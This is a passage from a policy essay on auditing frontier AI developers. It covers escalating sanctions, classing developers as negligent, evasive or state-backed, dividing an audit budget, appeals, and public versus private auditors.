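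The best reply to the criticism is that the pyramid governs how a regulator responds to a violation, and doesn't limit the evidence it can demand beforehand. Officials can have a friendly conversation with a reactor's operator while the reactor is shut down. An AI regulator could hold back a dangerous model until outsiders had tested its safeguards, and still treat a failed test as a fault to fix. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If a model could do serious harm inside the company, the regulator would have to step in before the company used it internally, or even before training.

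Escalating in response to violations doesn't help with a developer that hides them, because a regulator can't respond to what it hasn't noticed. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company that behaved well at the planned audits never triggered additional ones. Officials can be courteous to a developer's managers, but auditors still have to collect evidence that would reveal a lie.

Baldwin and Black describe other weaknesses of the pyramid. Some regulators meet a firm too rarely to work their way up it, though this should matter less for frontier developers, which release models every few months. Some sanctions are so severe that nobody believes the regulator will use them, and closing one of a country's few leading AI companies might be an example. Critics also find it unfair that a cooperative firm can do widespread harm and receive a light penalty while an uncooperative firm is punished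 heavily for a minor breach.

Intermediate sanctions would make the threats more believable. In the scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch, a laboratory first gets a plan for correcting its faults, with perhaps 90 days to fix moderate ones and 30 to fix critical ones. If it fails to carry out the plan, it could be fined, with example fines ranging from $100,000 for poor documentation to $10 million plus $5 million a day for the worst security failures. The regulator could also halt training or deployment after severe or repeated violations.

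The scheme would need two changes for the most dangerous models. The regulator should be able to suspend the affected work on the first day, because thirty days is a long time to leave a critical weakness open. The cap on total fines, set at a share of annual revenue such as 2 percent, would also need to change. A company with revenue of $500 million would reach a 2 percent cap with the $10 million fine, so the daily fines would add nothing, and a state-funded laboratory with no revenue would owe nothing.

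A 2016 review of corporate crime research by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which Braithwaite cites in *responsive regulation*, found that combinations of measures deterred offending better than most single measures. This supports having a range of responses but doesn't show that regulators should use them in a particular order. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) notes that gradual escalation has been hard to carry out, and suggests that officials like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want.

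### Should the model's hazard decide?

One could object that oversight shouldn't depend on the developer's class. If two companies have the same dangerous model, a failure at either could do the same damage, so both should face the same checks. A model's hazard also seems easier to measure than its developer's honesty.

The objection is right about the stakes, but an auditor learns less from the same check when a company hides things. The overseer should use the hazard to decide how sure it needs to be, and the developer's assumed class to decide what evidence could make it that sure.

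| Assumed class | Low-hazard model | High-hazard model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Written answers, release records, a few repeated tests | Full test histories, logs compared with traffic, a test of every safeguard before release |
| Evasive | Model answers collected through ordinary accounts, secret audit dates, protection for whistleblowers | White-box access, compute accounting checked against suppliers' records, evaluators on site |
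| State-backed | Outside tests of the released model, records of ownership and chip sales | Hardware checked for tampering, inspections at short notice, a nationwide search for chips |

Auditors could now do everything the negligent row requires and most of what the low-hazard column requires, if developers gave them access. For an evasive developer with a high-hazard model, they have some of the methods but can't do a complete audit, because they can't be sure of finding chips they don't know about. No current method can provide the assurance needed for a state-backed developer with a high-hazard model.

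The low-hazard column has a weakness too, because the overseer learns how dangerous a model is largely from tests that the developer can influence. An evasive developer could show the auditors a weak model while hiding a stronger one. Relying on the developer's word would assume that it is honest, so the overseer should treat a developer as low-hazard only if it lacks the chips to build a high-hazard model or if auditors have accounted for how it used its chips.

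### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an overseer has $20 million a year to audit ten developers. An equal split would give each a $2 million audit. At the prices AVERI estimated, that could pay for moderate assurance (AAL-2) at all ten, but it would not pay for an audit designed to detect deception at any of them.

The next table shows another way to spend the same money. The number of developers in each group is invented.

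| Hazard and assumed class | Developers | Cost of each audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, negligent | 4 | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Low, evasive | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Low, state-backed | 1 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| High, negligent | 1 | $2 million | $2 million |
| High, evasive | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| High, state-backed | 1 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Random extra checks on any developer | | | $2 million |

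Half of the money goes to two developers, because an expensive audit could reveal the most there. The high-hazard, state-backed developer gets only $2 million, although it may be the most dangerous of the ten. More money for auditors wouldn't buy access that a government refuses or methods that engineers haven't finished. The $2 million would pay for tests of published models, research into chip sales and interviews with former employees. The overseer would have to say publicly that these checks fall far short of assurance.

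The riskiest decision in the table is to assume that one of the high-hazard developers is merely negligent. Suppose a concealed violation by such a developer would do $1 billion of damage, and a $5 million audit would have a 60 percent chance of catching it in time, compared with 10 percent for the $2 million audit. The extra $3 million would then prevent an average of $500 million of damage for each concealed violation, so the larger audit is worth the money if the chance of such a violation is more than 0.6 percent.

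If the violation would do only $20 million of damage, the chance would have to be more than 30 percent. So at a high-hazard developer, very little suspicion is enough to justify planning for evasion, and the overseer doesn't need to judge the developer's character accurately. On these figures, the developer in the fourth row should get the $5 million audit as well. The money shouldn't come from the random checks, because they protect against errors in the classification. Charging the developers a fee would be better.

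### Good behaviour until the checks relax

Any scheme that rewards good behaviour with fewer checks gives an evasive firm a reason to behave well for a while. Suppose a firm would gain 50 from a violation, but would forfeit that gain and pay 200 if caught. A 20 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter it. The overseer detects 40 percent of violations in the strict class and 10 percent in the lenient one, so the firm can comply until the overseer moves it to the lenient class and then break the rules.

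The firm would also lose its lenient status if caught, which is part of the remedy. If a return to strict checks would cost it another 100, the detection probability needed to deter it falls to about 14 percent, which is still more than the lenient class provides. The overseer can save money on a trusted developer, but it shouldn't let the chance of detection fall below the level that deters cheating. For a high-hazard model, the penalty may never be large enough to make a small chance of detection acceptable.

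Classification can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Britain's Financial Services Authority thought the bank Northern Rock was unlikely to fail and put it on a three-year review cycle, the longest available. The bank ran out of funding in September 2007, before the next full review. Baldwin and Black warn that regulators who target inspections by risk tend to concentrate on familiar dangers and neglect firms with low risk scores. Random inspections help because no firm can be sure that a low score will spare it from inspection.

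A developer might also rely on a partner in a stricter class. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a weak safety rule that applies only to companies that adapt a general-purpose model for particular uses. The model's original developer can then spend less on safety and leave those companies to reach the minimum, so the final product may be less safe than with no rule. In the paper's analysis, suitable standards for both sides avoided this problem. An overseer should check whether a lightly supervised developer is leaving its safety work to a partner.

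### Foreign developers and the right to appeal

Classifying developers by nationality would put a private company and a defence laboratory in the same class just because they were in the same country. It is still tempting, because nationality is easy to observe and acting on it is popular. Russia raised a similar objection to nuclear safeguards, arguing that judgments about individual states let inspectors reward loyalty and punish rivals. An agency that also promotes its own country's AI industry would have particular trouble convincing foreigners that it was impartial.

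The overseer should ask the same questions about every developer. Could a government order the developer to conceal evidence, or stop inspectors from entering? Does the developer get chips or money that its accounts don't show? An American company with secret defence contracts might raise concerns on some of these questions. To check for bias, the overseer could have a second team classify the same developers from files with names and countries removed, although with only ten developers the team might recognise most of them.

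An overseer that treats all developers the same way may still reach different results for them. If a country's law forbids a developer to hand over its records, the overseer has less evidence about that developer, even if the developer's managers would gladly cooperate. The overseer can then decline to give assurance, or refuse to let the model onto its market, without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

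A developer also needs a way to challenge its class, and the strength of that right should depend on the consequences for the developer. If the only consequence is a more thorough audit, a quick written review may be enough, because a mistake wastes some money and staff time. If the consequence is a fine or a long suspension, the overseer should have to prove a specific violation, and an assumption made to plan an audit should never count as proof.

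The developer should be able to dispute the facts behind its class, offer different evidence that would answer the same concern, and ask for a new decision when its circumstances change. A fixed expiry date would keep a classification from resting indefinitely on an old suspicion. For high-hazard models, any hold on release should stay in place during the appeal, so that a developer can't appeal just to release its model before checks are finished. These appeals should have a short deadline for a decision.

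Secret evidence makes appeals much harder. If an intelligence agency reports a hidden data centre, showing the developer the report might expose the source. British courts sometimes handle secret evidence by using *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who can see and challenge the evidence but generally can't discuss it with the person whose interests they represent. The advocate may therefore not know which innocent explanation to look for, but this is still better than a secret decision that nobody can contest.

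Publishing the classes would probably do more harm than good. Mitch and colleagues' scheme would name laboratories that break the security rules in an annual "blacklist". That may be fair after a proven breach, but a developer publicly listed as "evasive" because it had spare chips and strong rivals would have good reason to object. The overseer could instead publish what evidence each developer supplied and what that evidence couldn't rule out.

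### Who should do the auditing?

The auditor shouldn't decide the developer's class if the developer pays for the audit, because an auditor who chose a strict class might lose the client. A public body could decide instead and still let private firms do much of the auditing.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does what in nine audit regimes, most of them American. It divides an audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors. Governments tended to do more when the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, or a company's claims were expensive to check.

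For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need partial or full access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle company governance, security and tests that use only a model's outputs. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, and suggest funding it with both public money and industry fees.

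This division fits negligent developers well, since a licensed private auditor can repeat a test or find that a filter is off. For evasive developers, the public body should choose the auditor and be able to compel the developer and its suppliers to hand over records. The studies by Stein and colleagues and by Mitch and colleagues are better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. The first did not measure which arrangements worked best, and the second could not because little data on security results is public.

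The people who have to rely on private auditors may also not trust them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An auditor may be independent of the developers and still seem biased to others because of its views. Using several auditors with different backgrounds would help, as would letting a public body check their work.

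Few overseers have the necessary powers yet. The American electricity industry ran its own reliability rules for years, but some companies didn't follow them fully, and in 2005 Congress made the rules enforceable. AI oversight in the United States is still partly voluntary. California, New York and now Illinois have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but these laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three main bills in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but none has passed.

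State-backed developers need a different kind of authority. Stein and colleagues assumed that private companies would develop advanced AI and studied civilian audits within a single jurisdiction. A foreign government's laboratory would need inspectors whom that government had agreed to admit, probably from an international body. If the laboratory belonged to the overseer's own government, the auditors would have to report to the legislature or a court, because an agency that reports to the same ministers as the laboratory can't be independent of it.
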